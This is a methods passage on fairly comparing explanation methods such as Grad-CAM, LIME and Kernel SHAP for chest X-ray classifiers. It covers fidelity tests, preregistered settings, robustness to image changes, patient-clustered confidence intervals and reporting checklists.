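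The group follows a similar procedure but chooses each method's settings using only the fidelity measure, because a version that locates disease well may describe the classifier less accurately. It allows 12 combinations of settings per method, varying the layer and the way of enlarging the map for Grad-CAM, and the segmentation, fill and kernel width for LIME. It also publishes the scores for the default settings, since many hospitals will use the software unchanged.

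Equally tuned methods can still use different amounts of computation, because LIME and Kernel SHAP improve with more masks, while Grad-CAM uses none. Sharma and colleagues ran LIME with "50 samples and 1000 iterations" but do not explain which number refers to the masks. If LIME used 50 masks instead of the usual 1000, that could explain some of its erratic results.

The group reports two comparisons:

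- At default cost, each method runs as its software normally would.
- At equal cost, LIME and Kernel SHAP each get 1,000 classifier runs per image. Grad-CAM gets a similar amount of computing time, which it uses to average maps from slightly noisy copies of the X-ray.

Averaged Grad-CAM is a different method from plain Grad-CAM, so it has its own row in the results. The group also plots the scores of LIME and Kernel SHAP at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 masks. If LIME scores higher than Grad-CAM only at 10,000 masks, readers can decide whether the higher score is worth the longer wait.

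LIME and Kernel SHAP together require eight million classifier runs to explain 400 X-rays for each of ten trained classifiers, at 1,000 masks per map. The removal tests add about two million runs for three methods and three control maps, if each test has 20 steps, two removal orders and two fills.

### Common regions

The maps have to be comparable before testing. *NObSP* (2026), which introduces another explanation method, tests maps of the Grad-CAM family by removing whole regions, because their grids are too coarse for removing single pixels. It also warns that no measure is neutral across families of methods, so it reports several and describes the bias of each.

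The group divides every 224 × 224 pixel X-ray into a grid of 14 × 14 squares. The grid is independent of the methods being compared, whereas using LIME's superpixels would favour LIME. Each square's score is the average of its pixel scores, both positive and negative. Since this averaging can cancel out fine detail in a map, the group repeats the test with a finer grid of 28 × 28 squares.

The group also needs a rule for ordering squares with tied scores, because a large part of a Grad-CAM map may be zero. Software that breaks ties by position would remove these squares starting from the top left corner. The group orders tied squares at random and averages the results over several such orders.

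### Fixing the test in advance

In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) showed how much freedom researchers have if they choose the details of a test after seeing the results. They compared LRP, plain gradients and Kernel SHAP using settings common in published papers. Each dataset had 18 combinations of settings, made up of three numbers of pixels to remove per step, three fills (two kinds of random noise and a blur), and a choice of whether to rescale the maps.

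They then searched, for each method, for the combination that favoured it most. The table gives the results for 500 children's chest X-rays, and lower scores are better.

| Settings | LRP | Plain gradients | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour plain gradients | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

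The researchers could make any method finish first using settings that would not look suspicious to a reader. The gaps between plain gradients and Kernel SHAP are tiny and have no error bars, so chance may have decided which of them led. LRP's change is larger, from first place to last by about six points. Manipulation was harder on large photographs, where plain gradients stayed ahead whichever method the researchers tried to favour.

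Fidelity tests are particularly open to convenient choices of settings because they have at least three, whereas measures of overlap often have one or none. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every acceptable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. This leaves less room for a convenient choice, but someone still has to decide which combinations are acceptable, and a method's average rank depends on which other methods are compared.

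The published averages for the X-rays also contain an error. With three methods, the scaled ranks should add up to 1, but the averages of 0.21, 0.37 and 0.33 add up to 0.91. LRP's average has a standard deviation of zero, which would require LRP to have the same rank every time, but the table shows that its rank varied.

The group in the example chooses insertion minus deletion as its main measure and uses two fills, a blur and generated lung tissue. It includes random noise, an edge filter and a central blob as control maps. Before opening the final set, it publishes the code and a dated record of these choices. It may run other tests later if it labels them as unplanned.

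The plan should also prevent a measure from counting twice. Two of the six measures in Kowsar and colleagues' results, both based on gradually restoring a blurred image, have identical values in the supplement's tables. Removing one copy and recalculating the ranks for photographs on ResNet-50 changes Grad-CAM's average rank from 4.50, the second best of 11, to 5.2, which ties for third. The main article gives a rank of 2.67 for the same test, and it is unclear why. This discrepancy does not explain Grad-CAM's poor results on CT, because the supplement also gives it average ranks between 7.33 and 8.50 for the three CT datasets.

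### Failures and wrong predictions

The group reports a result for every X-ray in the final set. If a method returns an empty map, the test removes the squares in random order, so the map gets the same score as a random ranking. The group also reports how many maps were empty, since a method that fails on a fifth of patients may be unsuitable even if its average score is high.

Kowsar and colleagues included only networks with an AUC of at least 0.80, and excluded MedMNIST's two chest X-ray datasets, one for severe class imbalance and the other for highly variable scores. They also scored only images that the network classified correctly, so their results don't show how well the maps describe a classifier when it makes a mistake, which is when a clinician would most need an accurate map. The group in the example tracks the diagnosis the classifier predicted, and reports correct and incorrect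 predictions both together and separately.

### Compressed, noisy and low-contrast images

X-rays from another hospital may have different contrast or more compression. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, tested how such changes affect attribution maps. They used eight networks, three MedMNIST datasets and ten attribution methods, including Grad-CAM but not LIME or SHAP.

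The table shows Grad-CAM results for two convolutional networks on photographs of skin lesions. A similarity of 1 means that a map is identical to the one for the unaltered image.

| Change to the image | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 map similarity | ConvNeXt accuracy | ConvNeXt map similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 1 | 93% | 1 |
| Lower contrast | 90% | 0.92 | 93% | 0.60 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.71 | 83% | 0.45 |
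| Speckle noise | 73% | 0.68 | 75% | 0.38 |

Lower contrast changed ConvNeXt's maps considerably but not its accuracy. A model that stays accurate at another hospital may therefore still produce different maps there.

Which method was most stable depended on how the researchers compared the maps. For compressed images on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ had a higher similarity to the original map than SmoothGrad (0.78 against 0.61). But its pixel-by-pixel distance from the original map, where lower is better, was much worse (25.9 against 9.6). Part of that gap may be because a broad highlight has more high-scoring pixels that can change.

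A faithful map should change when the classifier responds to an image differently, as ResNet-50 evidently did when compression lowered its accuracy from 91% to 77%, so a change in the map isn't necessarily an error. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, address this by keeping only images whose prediction stays the same. Their filter removes the clearest cases of changed behaviour, but a classifier can still reach the same diagnosis from different evidence.

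The group in the example makes compressed and low-contrast copies of its final X-rays, repeats the fidelity test on them, and separately reports how the maps change. If LIME scores highest on the original X-rays but not on the compressed ones, the group should limit its claim to images of the original quality.

### Paired differences and repeated patients

Every method explains the same X-rays, so the group subtracts Grad-CAM's score from LIME's for each X-ray. Separate confidence intervals for the two methods do not use this pairing, so they can overlap even when one method is consistently better.

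Suppose that each of the 400 differences is an average over the five trained copies of the DenseNet. Their mean is 0.025 in LIME's favour and their standard deviation is 0.20. If the X-rays were independent, the standard error would be

0.20 / √400 = 0.010

and the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.005 to 0.045. The group would conclude that LIME is better, but by less than the 0.05 it cares about.

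But the X-rays come from 100 patients. Someone with a pacemaker or an unusually shaped chest has these features on all four images, so a method that does well on one is likely to do well on the others. Suppose the correlation between differences from the same patient is 0.5. With m images per patient and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean increases by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5

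The 400 X-rays provide only as much information as 160 independent ones, so the standard error rises to 0.010 × √2.5, or 0.016, and the interval widens to −0.006 to 0.056. The data no longer support either conclusion, because LIME may be slightly worse than Grad-CAM or better by more than 0.05.

Even an unlimited number of X-rays from each of these patients would not solve this, because the standard error could not fall below 0.20 × √(0.5/100), or 0.014, and the interval would still include zero. The study would need more patients, about 314 with four X-rays each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.025.

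In practice, the group doesn't need to know the correlation. It can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Draw 100 patients at random from the 100 in the study, allowing repeats.
2. Include all the X-rays of each patient drawn, twice if the patient appears twice.
3. Calculate the mean difference.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

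Drawing individual X-rays instead of patients would give the same overly narrow interval. The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues kept patients together when it split the data but calculated its intervals per sample. Each sample is one breast, so a woman can contribute two. This narrows the intervals less than having four images per patient would, but the published intervals do not account for it.

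### Two kinds of random seed

The interval of −0.006 to 0.056 applies to the five trained copies in the study. A claim about DenseNet-121 networks in general also has to allow for differences between copies. Suppose the mean differences for the five copies are 0.045, 0.010, 0.030, −0.005 and 0.045. Their standard deviation is 0.022, and the combined standard error is roughly

√(0.016² + 0.022²/5) = 0.019

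The interval widens to about −0.012 to 0.062. The study has five networks of this design, so treating the 2,000 results from testing each on 400 X-rays as independent would make the interval far too narrow. Da Silva's correlation had a similar flaw, since its 15 points came from only three networks.

LIME and Kernel SHAP have their own random seeds, so the group runs each method three times per X-ray and classifier and measures how much the score varies between runs. It averages the scores rather than the maps, because an averaged map contains less noise and would score higher than the map a user gets from a single run.

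Suppose reruns account for a standard deviation of 0.10 in the differences, out of a total of 0.20. Because variances add, reruns contribute a quarter of the total variance (0.01 out of 0.04). Removing all of it would narrow the interval for the five copies only from ±0.031 to ±0.029, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between patients. A group with limited computing time should therefore use it for more patients before more reruns.

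### Correcting for several tests

With three pairs of methods, two network designs and two fills, the group has 12 comparisons to report. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The Holm correction controls this risk. The group sorts the 12 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and treats that result and all later ones as non-significant.

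The group can exempt one comparison from the correction for multiple comparisons by naming it as the main one in its plan. It chooses LIME against Grad-CAM on the DenseNet with the blurred fill, so the correction applies only to the other 11. The group also publishes each X-ray's score with an anonymous patient number, so that others can check the intervals or include the study in a meta-analysis.

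### Checklists and toolkits

The most relevant reporting checklist is *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, by Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025). Under its 14 items, researchers state the purpose of their explanations, have clinicians rate them, examine possible bias and describe limitations. The EQUATOR Network includes the checklist in its library of reporting guidelines for health research, on the page *Clinician-informed explainable artificial intelligence evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*.

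CLIX-M would improve many published studies, but it omits much of what can reverse a fidelity ranking. For images, it measures the "correctness" of an explanation by IoU and hit rate, which measure plausibility. It recommends resampling the data and retraining the classifier with different seeds, but doesn't mention keeping a patient's images together. It has no items on fills, control maps or equal tuning.

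The checklist is also new, and Brankovic and colleagues call it provisional. They plan to seek agreement from a wider group of experts. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* notes that the checklist still needs testing in clinical settings, and that no validated instrument covers both technical fidelity and clinical relevance. *Clinical XAI*, a tutorial that offers its own design checklists, found that studies are inconsistent in how they report agreement between raters and effects on subgroups.

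Quantus, a software package, makes the calculations easier. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), it includes more than 30 measures and lets users add their own, but supplies no datasets. Researchers still have to choose a measure that suits their claim, and the package's settings can change the result. For all but one of its measures, *Hidden Monotonicity* switched off an option that takes the absolute value of every attribution score. With that option on, a deletion test could remove strong evidence against pneumonia as if it were evidence for it.

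*XAI-Units* is a toolkit that uses networks whose behaviour is known, so a user can tell whether a poor score comes from the explanation method or the classifier. The group could run its methods on these networks first to catch programming errors, although success on a simple network would not validate the methods for X-rays.

In *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a framework for assessing explanations in medical imaging. They tried out three of its four criteria on synthetic mammograms, using two methods related to Grad-CAM. The FDA also offers software for evaluating heatmaps from medical images. In its *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog*, the agency warns that its tools do not replace recognised standards and that it has not assessed their suitability for any specific use. A company therefore can't present a score from one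 of these tools as official approval of an explanation method.

### The strongest claim each design allows

The table covers the case where the result clearly favours one method. Each design in rows two to five adds to the one above it, and the last three are separate kinds of study.

| Design | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| One trained classifier, default settings, one fidelity measure | This version of the method scored higher on this test |
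| The same, with control maps and several fills chosen in advance | The maps contain more information about this classifier than the controls do, and the ranking holds for the fills tested |
| Also equal tuning, separate final patients and intervals that allow for repeated patients | The tuned method scores higher on this classifier for similar patients |
| Also several trained copies of one network design | The method tends to score higher on networks of this design trained on these data |
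| Also several network designs, diseases and hospitals | The method is likely to score higher in similar settings, with a prediction interval to show how often it may not |
| Images with planted evidence that the classifier is known to use | The method finds that kind of evidence in that task |
| Overlap with clinicians' outlines | The maps are more plausible |
| Randomised reader study with and without maps | The maps change the performance of similar clinicians on similar cases |
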